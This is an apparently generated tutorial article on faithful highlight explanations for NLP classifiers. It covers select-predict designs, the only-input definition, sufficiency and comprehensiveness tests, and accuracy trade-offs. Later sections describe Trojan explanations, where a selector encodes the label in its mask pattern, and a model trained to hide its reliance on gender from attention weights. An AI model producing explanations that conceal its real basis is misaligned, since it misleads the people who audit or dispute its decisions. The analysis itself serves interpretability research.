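# Faithful highlights: when the highlighted text is provably the predictor's only input, and why that is not enough

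## What a highlight claims, and faithfulness as the predictor's only input

In machine learning, a highlight is an explanation that marks the parts of an input that supposedly account for a model's output. Highlights are most common in natural language processing, mainly for text classifiers, which are programs that read a document and assign it a label, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Most modern classifiers are neural networks with millions of learned parameters or more, and nobody can tell from inspecting those parameters why a given review was labeled positive. A few marked words seem to explain the label, but whether they do depends on their faithfulness, which loosely means how accurately an explanation represents the process that produced the output.

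Much of the literature calls a highlight a "rationale" or "extractive rationale". Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, argue for "highlight" because "rationale" has several meanings in the field and "rationalization" suggests a human intent behind the choice of highlighted words that the model may not have.

*Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024), a survey of more than 110 explanation methods, uses the short review "This movie is great. I love it." as an example. Suppose a classifier labels it positive. The table gives two explanations of that label, with scores invented for illustration.

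| Word | Feature attribution (score) | Highlight (mask) |
|---|---|---|
| This | 0.01 | 0 |
| movie | 0.04 | 0 |
| is | 0.00 | 0 |
| great | 0.52 | 1 |
| I | 0.02 | 0 |
| love | 0.38 | 1 |
| it | 0.03 | 0 |

A feature attribution scores each word by how much it mattered, and software usually displays the scores as a heat map, with stronger colour for higher scores. A highlight is a binary mask in which each word is either in or out. A cut-off turns scores into a mask. Keeping the top two words here gives "great" and "love", and keeping only the top one gives "great", so the highlight depends partly on a choice that has nothing to do with the model. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each label, sets the cut-off for each dataset at the average length of the human markings.

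Either way, the marks amount to a claim that "great" and "love" mattered to the label and that the other five words mattered less or not at all. A reader cannot check this claim by looking at the marks, because two systems can produce the same mask over the same review even if one used only those two words and the other used all seven.

### Selector and predictor

One way to back up the claim is to build the model so that the unmarked words cannot reach the part that outputs the label. This design goes back to *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016), which split the classifier into two neural networks. Lei et al. called them the generator and the encoder, but later authors call them the selector and the predictor. The selector reads the whole text and chooses some of its words. The predictor receives only those words and outputs the label.

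The chosen text had to be short and coherent, which Lei and colleagues took as a stand-in for being interpretable, and it had to suffice for nearly the same prediction as the full text. In their main example, a customer reviews a beer and gives it five stars for its look. A model that predicts those five stars should pick out the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" and leave out the remarks about aroma. Nobody had marked such phrases in the training data. The two networks learned together from the ratings, with a penalty for long and scattered selections.

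Jacovi and Goldberg write the design as a formula. Let x be the input, a sequence of n words in numerical form, and let Y be the set of possible labels. The selector m_s takes x and returns a mask h, a string of n zeros and ones. The symbol ⊙ stands for multiplication position by position, so that h ⊙ x keeps each word where the mask has a one and blanks it where the mask has a zero. The result h ⊙ x is the highlighted text. The predictor m_p takes the highlighted text and returns a label in Y. The whole select-predict model m is then

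m(x) = m_p(m_s(x) ⊙ x)

For the film review, the selector m_s reads all seven words and returns h = (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0). Multiplying the review by h blanks five words and leaves "great" and "love" at positions four and six. The predictor m_p receives this masked text and outputs "positive". The full text x appears twice in the formula, once inside the selector and once beside the multiplication sign, but it reaches the predictor only through the mask.

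Jacovi and Goldberg report that the literature accepts a highlight from such a model as faithful "if the highlighted text was provably the only input to the predictor." They criticise this only-input definition, but they describe the practice correctly. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, call their own select-predict model faithful by construction because the snippet was the only text available to the predictor. DeYoung and colleagues likewise view models of this kind as inherently faithful, so they left out faithfulness measurements for these models and reported only how well the selections matched human markings.

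The proof that the highlighted text is the predictor's only input rests on how the system is built and needs no experiment on its behaviour. If the code blanks the unselected words before the predictor runs, those words cannot enter the predictor's computation, however complex or opaque the predictor is. Jain and colleagues present this as the main attraction of the design. But the guarantee covers only the predictor and leaves open how the selector chose the words.

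The definition also doesn't require a highlight to include all the evidence for the label. If the selector had passed on only "great", the highlight would be faithful, although "love" supports the same label just as well. Jain and colleagues mention a proposal by Yu and colleagues (2019) that a rationale should also be comprehensive, meaning it contains all the relevant information. A select-predict model can fail this requirement and still meet the only-input definition.

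In their opinion piece *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn that a design described as "inherently interpretable" is only claimed to be so until someone verifies it. Their example is attention, a mechanism by which a network weights some positions in a text more heavily than others. Researchers at first took attention weights as a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on that. Jacovi and Goldberg also call for a graded notion of faithfulness, since any explanation simplifies the model and so deviates from it on some inputs. The only-input definition can be binary because it concerns only which words one component had access to, not how the whole model reasons. Four years later, Lyu and colleagues still found no consistent formal definition of faithfulness in the field, and observed that authors tend to define it ad hoc through whichever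 test they run.

### Faithful and plausible

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to people. It is easy to confuse with faithfulness because a convincing highlight makes the model seem to work properly. Lyu and colleagues use two extreme cases to separate them. A printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but convince nobody. An explanation made by asking people which words they would rely on themselves would be perfectly plausible, even though it would have nothing to do with the model.

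Explanations that are plausible but unfaithful are dangerous in practice. Jacovi and Goldberg's opinion piece gives the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation reflects the model's reasoning. Lyu and colleagues describe an experiment that shows how such a belief could be wrong. Pruthi and colleagues (2020) trained a model to put very little attention on "he" and "she" while it still relied on gender for its predictions. Anyone who looked at the attention weights would have found no sign of bias.

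People's approval of a highlight cannot measure its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning, they would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Yet much of the published evidence for highlights is agreement with human markings. When Lei and colleagues tested their beer model, 96.3% of the words it selected for appearance fell in sentences that annotators had assigned to appearance, compared with 80.6% for a model based on attention and 38.3% for a simpler classifier based on word pairs. These figures support the plausibility of the selections, but any support for their faithfulness comes from the model's design.

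Highlights can meet the only-input definition of faithfulness and still differ greatly from what people mark. In the benchmark results of DeYoung and colleagues, a version of the Lei model trained without human markings predicted the labels of film reviews with an F1 score of 0.92 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). Its highlights overlapped with the human markings at an F1 of only 0.32, whereas individual annotators reached about 0.80 against the majority of their fellow annotators.

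Lyu and colleagues point out that an implausible highlight is generally ambiguous. If an explanation of a sentiment classifier highlights "the" and "a" but not "awesome", either the model really relies on function words, perhaps because of an accidental pattern in its training data, or the explanation is wrong about the model. The only-input definition removes part of this ambiguity. If the predictor provably received only "the" and "a", then it based its label on what those words and their selection conveyed, even if that looks absurd.

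### When the model has read everything

Most highlights in use today do not come from select-predict models. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis from Copenhagen, notes that researchers typically extract them post hoc, with techniques that work on almost any model because they leave it unchanged. Such a highlight cannot meet the only-input definition, because the model read the whole review and produced its label before a separate calculation scored the words. Showing only the two highest-scoring words does not change what the model read.

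Jain and colleagues explain why the scores can mislead. In a modern network, the vector for a word also carries information from the words around it. In "not great", the vector at the position of "great" may already contain the "not". A high score at that position therefore reflects an unknown mixture of words, and a heat map that colours only "great" misplaces the source of the information. Their method still starts with such scores. It applies a cutoff to the scores to obtain snippets, then trains a new predictor that receives only the snippets. The highlight is then faithful with respect to the new predictor, even if the scores poorly explained the original model.

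The definition fails in the same way for a language model that explains itself. *Lost in Interpretation* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2026) prompted two such models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, to output a label, then pieces of evidence copied word for word from the input, then an explanation in prose. The copied pieces form a highlight that may look just like a selector's, but the model generates all three parts in a single pass with access to the entire input, and no component is restricted to the copied words. Free prose falls further short of the definition. Jacovi and Goldberg note that a generator trained on human-written explanations is optimised mainly for plausibility and offers no guarantee of faithfulness.

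### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

When there is no proof, researchers test the marked words by deleting text. The standard pair of tests comes from DeYoung and colleagues, who built on work by Yu and colleagues. Let p be the probability the model gives the label it predicted from the full text.

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the highlighted words)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(highlighted words only)

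In the film review example, suppose the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 on the full text. Without "great" and "love", the probability falls to 0.40, so comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55. A high value is good because it means the removed words mattered. With only "great" and "love", the probability is 0.91, so sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.91 = 0.04. Many readers find it confusing that a low value is good for sufficiency. It means the model lost little confidence when all the other words were removed.

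The sufficiency test is informative for a heat map, but it adds nothing about the predictor in a select-predict model, because the predictor's output already comes from the highlighted words alone. DeYoung and colleagues averaged both measures over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words so that the results would not depend on one cut-off. They compared three ways of scoring words for the same film-review classifier: attention weights; gradients, which measure how strongly the output reacts to a small change in a word's vector; and LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the text. They used random scores as a baseline.

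| Scoring method | Agreement with human markings (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

LIME did best on both deletion tests, but it matched human judgments hardly better than random scores did. Attention matched them best, so anyone choosing a method by how sensible its highlights look would have chosen attention.

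Banerjee and colleagues found a similar split for self-explaining language models. In their label-based version of the tests, comprehensiveness is the share of cases in which masking the cited evidence changes the label, and sufficiency is the share in which the evidence alone preserves it. Higher is better for both. One of their tasks was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. When Qwen received this task in Hindi and had to explain itself in English instead of Hindi, comprehensiveness fell from 0.719 to 0.461 and sufficiency rose from 0.253 to 0.387. For Bengali, agreement with human evidence rose from 0.375 to 0.507. Accuracy barely changed. The cited words supported the label better on their own, but the model depended on them less. A change in the amount of text cited would not easily produce this, since citing fewer words should lower both measures.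 For Chinese input, however, agreement with people fell as well, and on hate-speech detection English explanations did worse on both counts.

Researchers still usually use variants of the two tests for current language models. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, mask or keep the one to five highest-scoring words of a short text, or up to 5% of a long one, and measure the change in the answer's log probability.

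The known weakness of all these tests is that they feed the model text unlike anything it was trained on. Deleting two words from the film review leaves "This movie is. I it." If the model's confidence falls, the cause may be the missing evidence, or the model may simply behave erratically on broken sentences. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives a clean example. A network is trained to classify single words as positive or negative, and each word's importance is then tested by replacing it with a special mask symbol that never occurred in the training data. The network's output for that symbol depends largely on how the designers set up the network and on the random numbers with which training began. Every importance score compares the original prediction with that output, so the scores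 also depend largely on these factors, although people expect them to reflect what the model learned from data.

The remedies have drawbacks. Lyu and colleagues discuss one by Hooker and colleagues (2019), who also delete the supposedly important features from the training data and retrain the model. Image classifiers retrained this way stayed fairly accurate with 90% of the input removed, which suggests that much of the accuracy loss in ordinary deletion tests occurs because the inputs are unlike the training data. But the retrained model is no longer the model that needed explaining. Hase and colleagues instead train the original model on an additional copy of each example with most of its words randomly removed. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average across six datasets and made the models much more robust to masked text, but it only helps someone who can still influence the training.

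Lyu and colleagues also object that deletion tests assume each word contributes independently, which is false for "not" and "great", and that they treat one explanation method, deletion itself, as the ground truth for all the others. Their survey leaves these tests off its list of recommended evaluations. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models (2026)*, another survey, adds that faithfulness measures can contradict one another. For example, the explanations that score best on how few words must be removed to change the label may score worst on sufficiency.

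Prose explanations have no marked words to delete, so researchers test them in other ways. In the most common test, which Sun describes, the tester inserts a word that changes the model's answer and then checks whether the explanation mentions that word. For chain-of-thought reasoning, the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its answer, testers alter the steps and see whether the answer changes, or plant a misleading hint in the input and see whether the reasoning mentions it. Critics object that some of these tests measure only whether a model is consistent with itself. Sun found that training a model to do better on one such measure does not reliably improve it on others. These tests fall far short of proving what a component received, but they can be used on systems for which no such proof exists.

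### Three uses for a highlight

In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations*, Jacovi and Goldberg name three uses by which to judge whether a highlight is useful: disputing a decision, debugging a model and taking advice from it.

A person who disputes a decision, in a legal setting for instance, can object that the model wrongly ignored words outside the highlight, or accept the selection and object that the highlighted words should have led to a different result. A developer can sort errors the same way, which helps because the two kinds need different fixes. If the film classifier calls a warm review negative, the highlight should show whether the model selected the wrong words or drew the wrong conclusion from the right ones.

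In the advice case, the user does not know the right answer. They may trust the model and learn from the highlight which part of the text was relevant. Or they may adjust their trust based on whether the highlight fits their own idea of what should matter, and become wary if, for example, it consists of punctuation and filler words.

Better user decisions are poor evidence that highlights are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg's opinion piece describes an imaginary system that marks random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust answers with sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though the marked words have nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

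## Building a predictor that sees only the highlight, and checking what is proved

The training data for a select-predict model usually contain labels but no marked words, so the selector has to learn from the labels alone which words to pass on. This is difficult because training relies on the gradient, which measures how the error would change if each parameter moved slightly. The training software uses it to shift every parameter in the direction that lowers the error. But a binary mask either includes a word or leaves it out, so a tiny change to the selector usually leaves the mask, and so the error, unchanged, and the gradient provides no direction for the shift.

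Three designs published between 2016 and 2020 avoid this problem. They differ in how they train the selector, but the finished models all have the same form, and the proof about the predictor's input depends only on the finished model.

### Three ways to train the selector

Lei and colleagues made the selection random during training. Their selector gives each word a probability, and the software draws a mask from these probabilities. In one version it draws each word independently. In another, a word's probability also depends on the words already drawn, which helps the selector pick out phrases. The predictor receives the drawn words and outputs a rating. Each draw has a cost, which is the squared error of that rating plus a penalty:

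penalty = λ₁ × (number of selected words) + λ₂ × (number of switches between selected and unselected)

The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how much brevity and continuity count. Lei and colleagues set λ₂ to twice λ₁ when they compared the model's selections with human markings. With this setting, a longer highlight can have a smaller penalty. In the film review "This movie is great. I love it.", marking "great" and "love" takes two words and four switches, so the penalty is 2λ₁ + 4λ₂ = 10λ₁. Marking the "I" between them as well takes three words but only two switches, so the penalty falls to 3λ₁ + 2λ₂ = 7λ₁. A word may therefore be marked only because it joins two others.

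Training should lower the average cost over all possible masks, but a text of n words has 2ⁿ of them. That is 128 for the film review and more than 10⁴³ for a beer review of average length, which has 145 words. Lei and colleagues therefore used REINFORCE, a technique from reinforcement learning that needs only a few random draws. Let p(z|x) be the probability of drawing mask z for text x, and let θ stand for the selector's parameters. The software averages the following quantity over the draws and uses the result as the selector's gradient:

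cost(z) × ∂ log p(z|x) / ∂θ

This makes masks with a higher loss less likely relative to those with a lower loss. The predictor learns from the same sampled masks by ordinary backpropagation, because its gradient doesn't have to pass through the mask.

A few draws from so many possible masks give a noisy estimate, so results vary between training runs. Jain and colleagues trained a version of this design five times on sentences from film reviews, changing only the random seed. Its F1 score ranged from 0.49, about as good as guessing between two labels, to 0.83.

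Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, replaced the yes-or-no draw with one that can also land in between. For each word, their selector outputs two positive numbers, a and b, which set the shape of a probability distribution between 0 and 1. The software then takes three steps:

1. It draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and converts it to k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a).
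2. It stretches the result to t = l + (r − l)k, where l lies slightly below 0 and r slightly above 1.
3. It clips anything outside the range from 0 to 1, so that the mask value is h = min(1, max(0, t)).

Suppose a and b are both 0.5, l is −0.1 and r is 1.1, the values that Bastings and colleagues use in an illustration. If u is 0.1, then t is about −0.06 and h is exactly 0. If u is 0.9, then t is about 1.08 and h is exactly 1. If u is 0.5, h is 0.575. Over many draws, about 16% of the mask values are exactly 0, about 21% are exactly 1, and the rest are in between. All the randomness is in u, which does not depend on the selector, so when h is between 0 and 1, a small change in a or b changes h by a small amount that the software can compute, and the gradient passes through the mask.

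Bastings and colleagues also let the developer set a target for the share of words selected, for example 10%. The weight of the penalty rises while the model selects more than the target and falls when it selects less. On the beer reviews, their model selected exactly the share they asked for, whereas Lei and colleagues had to try different values of λ₁ until the highlights were a suitable length.

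Jain and colleagues gave up on training the two networks together. Their method, FRESH, uses word scores from an ordinary classifier to select snippets, then trains a new classifier on the snippets alone. The scores came from attention weights or gradients. To select the snippets, they kept either the k highest-scoring words or the run of k consecutive words with the highest total. A separate extractor network can learn to imitate these selections. This optional extractor did not improve results by itself, but it lets developers mix in human markings. Doing so helped slightly on abstracts of medical trials but not on a reading-comprehension task.

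On the same film-review sentences, the best version of FRESH scored between 0.80 and 0.82 across its runs. It also has no penalty weights to tune. But FRESH does not use the new classifier's errors to train the extractor, so training the classifier cannot restore a decisive word that the extractor leaves out.

### What an inspector must check

Whether the highlight is the predictor's only input depends on what the finished predictor receives each time it runs, not on how it was trained. Several details of the code can break the proof.

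Hidden words must have a weight of exactly zero. If a model multiplies a word's vector by 0.01 instead, the vector still points in the same direction, and the next layer of the network can scale it up again. This rules out models that merely give the unmarked words little attention. In the model of Bastings and colleagues, the mask can take values between 0 and 1 even after training. At test time the software checks whether 0, 1 or something in between is most likely for each word, and in the last case it uses an intermediate value. Bastings and colleagues count every word with a weight above zero as selected, so the proof holds. It would fail if somebody displayed only the words with a weight above one half. Even when every selected word is displayed, the predictor also receives each word's weight, which a binary highlight does not show.

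Masking must also come before the network mixes information between words. A mask applied after several layers removes the vector for "not" but may leave its influence in the vector for "great". Bastings and colleagues mask the individual word vectors before the predictor combines them. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) draws the same distinction for images. Late masking covers parts of a feature map computed from the whole image, while early masking covers parts of the image itself. In a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, early masking has to block attention to the covered parts in every layer.

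The text classifier in *You Only Forward Once* (Jiang, Duan and colleagues, 2023) would fail this check. It gradually discards unimportant words as the text passes through the network, and the words left at the end form the highlight. By then their vectors have mixed with those of the discarded words. Jiang and colleagues deliberately relaxed the requirement that the prediction be made from the highlight, asking only that the highlight support it. Their highlights may still be useful, but the only-input proof does not cover them.

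Some designs use the same encoder, the part of a network that turns words into vectors, for both the selector and the predictor. This is harmless as long as the encoder runs again on the masked text. If the predictor instead reuses vectors from the selector's pass over the full text, it receives information about the hidden words.

The inspector should also look for other inputs. In the reading-comprehension task that Jain and colleagues used, the model uses a passage to judge whether a proposed answer to a question is correct. The highlight covers only the passage, but the predictor also receives the full question and answer. The highlighted text is therefore not the predictor's only input, and the guarantee applies only to the passage.

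The display can also be wrong. The highlight on the screen must be the mask that the predictor used for this prediction, and a random selector can produce a different mask if it is run again. *Explainability as statistical inference* (Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of models whose prediction is an average over many masks and whose explanation is the average mask. A highlight made by applying a cut-off to that average may omit words that influenced the prediction through some of the masks.

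As Senetaire and colleagues point out, a text model can hide a word by deleting it or by replacing it with a padding symbol. Both methods satisfy the definition, but padding preserves the positions of the visible words and the length of the text, and the predictor can use this information.

To catch leaks, the inspector can keep the mask fixed, replace the hidden words with others, and run the predictor again. If the output changes, hidden text has leaked. If it stays the same, there could still be a leak that other replacements would reveal, so the proof has to come from the code. The mask must stay fixed because rerunning the selector may change the output even in a model without a leak.

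### What the proof establishes

In Jacovi and Goldberg's notation, m_s(x) is the mask, m_s(x) ⊙ x the highlighted text and m(x) the label. For a model that passes the inspection, the following holds for any two texts x and x′:

if m_s(x) ⊙ x = m_s(x′) ⊙ x′, then m(x) = m(x′)

In words, two texts that lead to the same highlighted text get the same label. This is all that the only-input definition guarantees about the model's output. Whole-system sufficiency is a stronger condition:

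if x′ has the same words as x wherever m_s(x) is 1, then m(x) = m(x′)

Under this condition, changing only unhighlighted words cannot change the label. The guarantee does not imply this condition, because the selector also reads the unhighlighted words. If they change, the selector may highlight different words, giving the predictor a different input.

This can happen in a model that works sensibly. Suppose the selector can pass on only one word of the film review. It picks "great", and the predictor outputs "positive". If someone then changes "love" to "hate", the selector picks "hate" and the predictor outputs "negative". Both highlights meet the only-input definition, but a reader who took the first to mean that "great" was enough to make the review positive would be wrong, because "great" is still in the edited review.

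In a more extreme case, the highlighted words do not matter at all. Suppose the input is three bits. The selector shows bit 1 if bit 3 is 1, and bit 2 otherwise. A dash replaces each hidden bit, so the predictor can tell a hidden bit from a visible 0. The predictor answers 1 if position 1 is visible, and 0 otherwise.

| Input | The predictor receives | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | – 0 – | 0 |
| 001 | 0 – – | 1 |
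| 010 | – 1 – | 0 |
| 011 | 0 – – | 1 |
| 100 | – 0 – | 0 |
| 101 | 1 – – | 1 |
| 110 | – 1 – | 0 |
| 111 | 1 – – | 1 |

The output equals bit 3 in every row, although the selector never shows bit 3. The system still meets the only-input definition, because the predictor receives only one visible bit and its position.

For the input 101, the highlight is the 1 in first position. Changing that visible bit gives 001, and the output stays 1. Changing the hidden bit 3 gives 100, and the output becomes 0. Across all eight inputs, flipping the visible bit never changes the output and flipping bit 3 always does, so whole-system sufficiency fails for every input. If the selector always shows exactly one bit, this requires at least three bits. With only two, the selector could keep one bit always hidden only by always showing the other, and then the choice of position would convey nothing.

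A mask can encode a label in the same way, and the only-input definition does not rule this out, though no one would build a text classifier like this on purpose.

Whole-system sufficiency would follow if the selection were stable, so that no change to the hidden words could change the mask, because the predictor would then receive the same text and give the same answer. None of the three training methods enforces this stability. For Lei and colleagues, sufficiency was only a goal of training. The loss they minimised compares the prediction with the true rating on the training texts, so it guarantees nothing about new or altered texts.

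Some published descriptions go beyond this limit. Jain and colleagues stay within it. They claim certainty only about which words contributed to the predictor's output, and say their method cannot readily explain why the extractor selected a snippet or how the predictor used it. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) instead infers from the same design that "the selected words were responsible for the classification." That inference fails in the three-bit system, where the classifier uses only the selected bit but bit 3 is responsible for the output. The 2025 paper on vision transformers also claims too much when it concludes that the second stage cannot use any information from outside the mask. The second stage cannot read the covered pixels, but the first stage used the whole image to place the mask.

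### Highlighting the whole text

The only-input definition also sets no limit on the highlight's length. If the selector returns a mask of all ones, the highlight is the full text and the model is an ordinary classifier. The highlight is still faithful by the definition, because it is provably the predictor's only input. It also achieves whole-system sufficiency, since there are no hidden words to change.

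Bastings and colleagues also observe that, without a penalty, nothing in the original design stops the selector from choosing the entire input. Senetaire and colleagues add that the networks' random starting values may prevent this, but that relying on them leaves the outcome to chance.

The problem also occurs in practice. Jain and colleagues found that the models of Lei and of Bastings tended to select either the whole text or none of it, so the researchers cut the selections to a fixed length before passing them to the predictor. *What to Learn, and How* (2021) lists frequently selecting every word or none as a known weakness of these models. When Bastings and colleagues tried to give Lei's design a target length, training became unstable and sometimes ended with every word selected.

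Developers therefore have to force highlights to be short. Lei and colleagues use a penalty that grows with every selected word. More recent models often use a penalty that grows as the share of selected words moves away from a preset level, as in *Breaking Free from MMI* (2025). FRESH fixes the length. Jain and colleagues set it to the average length of human markings where those existed, rounded to the nearest 10% of the document, and to 20% elsewhere.

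The developers, rather than the model, set these shares, and the number of words each share allows depends on the length of the text. For sentences with an average of 17 words, 20% is three or four words. For the long film reviews in the same study, which average 728 words, the chosen 30% is about 218. Both highlights meet the definition, but three words are much more useful than 218 to a reader who wants to dispute a decision. A fixed share also doesn't vary with the amount of evidence in a text, so a long review that one sentence settles gets as large a highlight as one with evidence spread over ten paragraphs.

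### The cost in accuracy

A predictor that receives a fifth of the text often does worse than one that receives all of it. Jacovi and Goldberg report the relative increase in error for the three designs, compared with a model of equivalent architecture that reads the full text. They took the results from earlier papers and their own experiments.

| Model | Film-review sentences (SST-2) | News topics (AG News) | Medical trials (Evidence Inference) | Reading comprehension (MultiRC) | Long film reviews (Movies) |
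|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues | 22.65% | 33.33% | 36.59% | 31.43% | 160% |
| Bastings and colleagues | 3.31% | 199.02% | 85.19% | 75% | not reported |
| FRESH | 90% | 50% | 9.76% | 0% | 20% |

When the full-text model makes few errors, even a small drop in F1 is a large relative increase in error. The 90% for FRESH corresponds to Jain and colleagues' published results, in which F1 fell from 0.90 to 0.81, so error, measured as the distance from a perfect score, rose from 0.10 to 0.19. The 160% for Lei's design likewise corresponds to a fall in F1 from 0.95 to 0.87. The 0% for FRESH on reading comprehension is slightly better than Jain and colleagues' own result, where F1 fell from 0.68 to 0.67 and error rose by about 3%.

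Jacovi and Goldberg warn that the architectures in their table differ, so it does not show which method is best. These differences can matter a lot. On the film-review sentences, the table gives the Bastings model an increase in error of only 3.31%. When Jain and colleagues rebuilt that model on BERT, a pretrained language model, and limited it to 20% of the words, its F1 was 0.60 against 0.90 for the full text, a 300% increase in error. Bastings and colleagues tested a version with five grades of sentiment and let the model keep about 40% of the words, and accuracy fell only from 47.4% to 45.84%.

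Selecting words can also improve a model's score. Lei and colleagues also trained their model to find similar questions on a forum for users of the Ubuntu operating system, where long descriptions contain much irrelevant detail. Using about 12% of the words, it scored 54.6 for mean average precision, a measure of how high the right questions rank in search results. A model that read the full body of each question scored 53.0. The selector helped by removing noise, although the question titles alone scored 60.0.

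Jacovi and Goldberg ask whether users should accept a loss of accuracy, since people can mark the reasons for their decisions without deciding any worse. Someone who needs medical advice, for example, may have no use for a model that explains itself but makes more mistakes. They blame the loss on the selector, which in effect has to summarise the text and does so imperfectly. A summary may be unsuitable for some tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, where a model may need nearly every word of both.

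Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Practical Gaps in Using Cross Entropy to Implement Maximum Mutual Information*, suggest a more specific cause. They tracked a selector during training on beer reviews and found that it soon settled on a narrow set of choices. After about 100 passes through the data, its selections changed by only about two words per review between consecutive training steps. The predictor then learns to handle these selections and little else. On some hotel-review datasets, predictors trained this way were much less accurate on the words people had marked than on the selector's own choices.

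All the losses in the table come from work published between 2016 and 2021, and they are hard to update from newer papers. Liu and colleagues, for example, include no classifier that reads the full text in their result tables, so the tables do not show how much accuracy is lost by using highlights. With a modified training procedure and about 15% of the words selected, they report accuracies of 81.5% to 83.9% for the appearance and palate of beers, compared with 78.2% and 75.0% for Lei's original design. On three sets of hotel reviews, both designs exceed 96%. With about 20% of the words, the new model reaches 67.1% on MultiRC and 82.1% on FEVER, a fact-checking task.

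Liu and colleagues call predictive accuracy "not a good metric" because it depends on many factors besides the quality of the highlight. They rank models mainly by overlap with human markings, which measures plausibility. Their stated aim is also to find the evidence in a text for its correct label rather than to explain a particular model's output. To measure how much accuracy a predictor loses on a given task by using only the highlight, a developer will have to train a full-text classifier of the same architecture and compare the two.

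## Checking whether the highlight pattern gives away the answer

A select-predict model can pass every check on its code, lose little accuracy, and still produce useless highlights. The selector reads the whole text, so it can infer the label and encode it in which words it selects. In the three-bit system, the position of the visible bit conveyed the label. Jacovi and Goldberg call such a highlight a Trojan explanation, meaning that it carries information in a way its reader would not expect. A reader assumes the highlighted words matter for their meaning, while the predictor may be using something else about them.

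Jacovi and Goldberg describe three forms:

- **A signal in the mask.** The selector marks words near the beginning of the text for one label and near the end for the other, or marks more than half of the words for one label and fewer for the other. The predictor can ignore the words and read the label off the pattern.
- **An arbitrary code in the words.** Commas stand for one label and full stops for another, or the label depends on the number of capital letters or the distance between dashes.
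- **A class chosen by default.** The selector passes on evidence for every class but one, and the predictor outputs the remaining class when it finds no evidence. A film classifier might highlight "great" and "love" in positive reviews and only neutral words in negative ones.

All three meet the only-input definition, but they don't serve the purposes people want highlights for. Someone who takes advice from the model sees seemingly random words and loses trust in a prediction that may be reasonable. A developer concludes that the selector processed the text incorrectly, when it may have processed it correctly and then encoded the result in the highlight.

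The definition depends on what a reader expects, so the list of possible codes is endless, and Jacovi and Goldberg concede that this makes Trojans hard to rule out formally. The related definition of an encoding explanation doesn't depend on the reader. An explanation is encoding if the choice of words reveals more about the label than the words themselves do.

### One word for positive, two for negative

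Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, show how to build a Trojan explanation on purpose:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the full texts.
2. Write a selector that runs this classifier and marks the first word if the output is positive, or the first two words if it is negative.
3. Train a predictor to reproduce the classifier's output from the marked words alone.

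Given "This movie is great. I love it.", the classifier outputs "positive", the selector passes on "This", and the predictor outputs "positive". Given "This movie is awful. I hate it.", the selector passes on "This movie", and the predictor outputs "negative". The predictor only has to check whether it received one word or two. The system can be as accurate as its classifier, but its highlights reveal nothing about why either review got its label.

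These highlights would make readers suspicious, so Zheng and colleagues also describe a disguised version. Its selector marks the three most positive words if the hidden classifier outputs "positive" and the three most negative words otherwise. The new highlights look sensible, but the decision still comes from a black box that takes the whole text as input. A single network can then learn to imitate the classifier and the selector together, so the design no longer shows a separate classifier. Zheng and colleagues argue that a flexible enough selector can learn the same behaviour in ordinary training, without anyone intending it.

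Training the selector to include all the relevant evidence, as Yu and colleagues proposed, would not solve the problem. The selector could mark both the evidence and the one- or two-word cue, and the predictor could still use only the cue. Zheng and colleagues remark that the extra words would even help to hide the cue.

### How much a mask can carry

A selector that marks 20 of 100 words can choose among about 5.4 × 10²⁰ masks. The mask can therefore carry up to about 69 bits of information, the base-2 logarithm of that number. Encoding the label takes only one bit if there are two possible labels, and fewer than five if there are 20.

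The usual restrictions on highlights still allow the selector to encode the answer in the pattern. If the 20 words have to be consecutive, as in one version of FRESH, the run can start at 81 different places, so its position can carry up to 6.3 bits. A fixed length prevents the selector from using the number of words as a signal, but it can still use their position.

Replacing each hidden word with a padding symbol lets the predictor reconstruct the entire mask. Deleting the hidden words instead would disrupt a code based on position, but not Zheng and colleagues' first construction, which depends only on the number of words.

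### Why training permits it

The training loss rewards correct labels and short highlights. It does not measure whether the predictor got the label from the meaning of the words, so a Trojan explanation that leads to equally accurate predictions gets the same reward as a sensible highlight.

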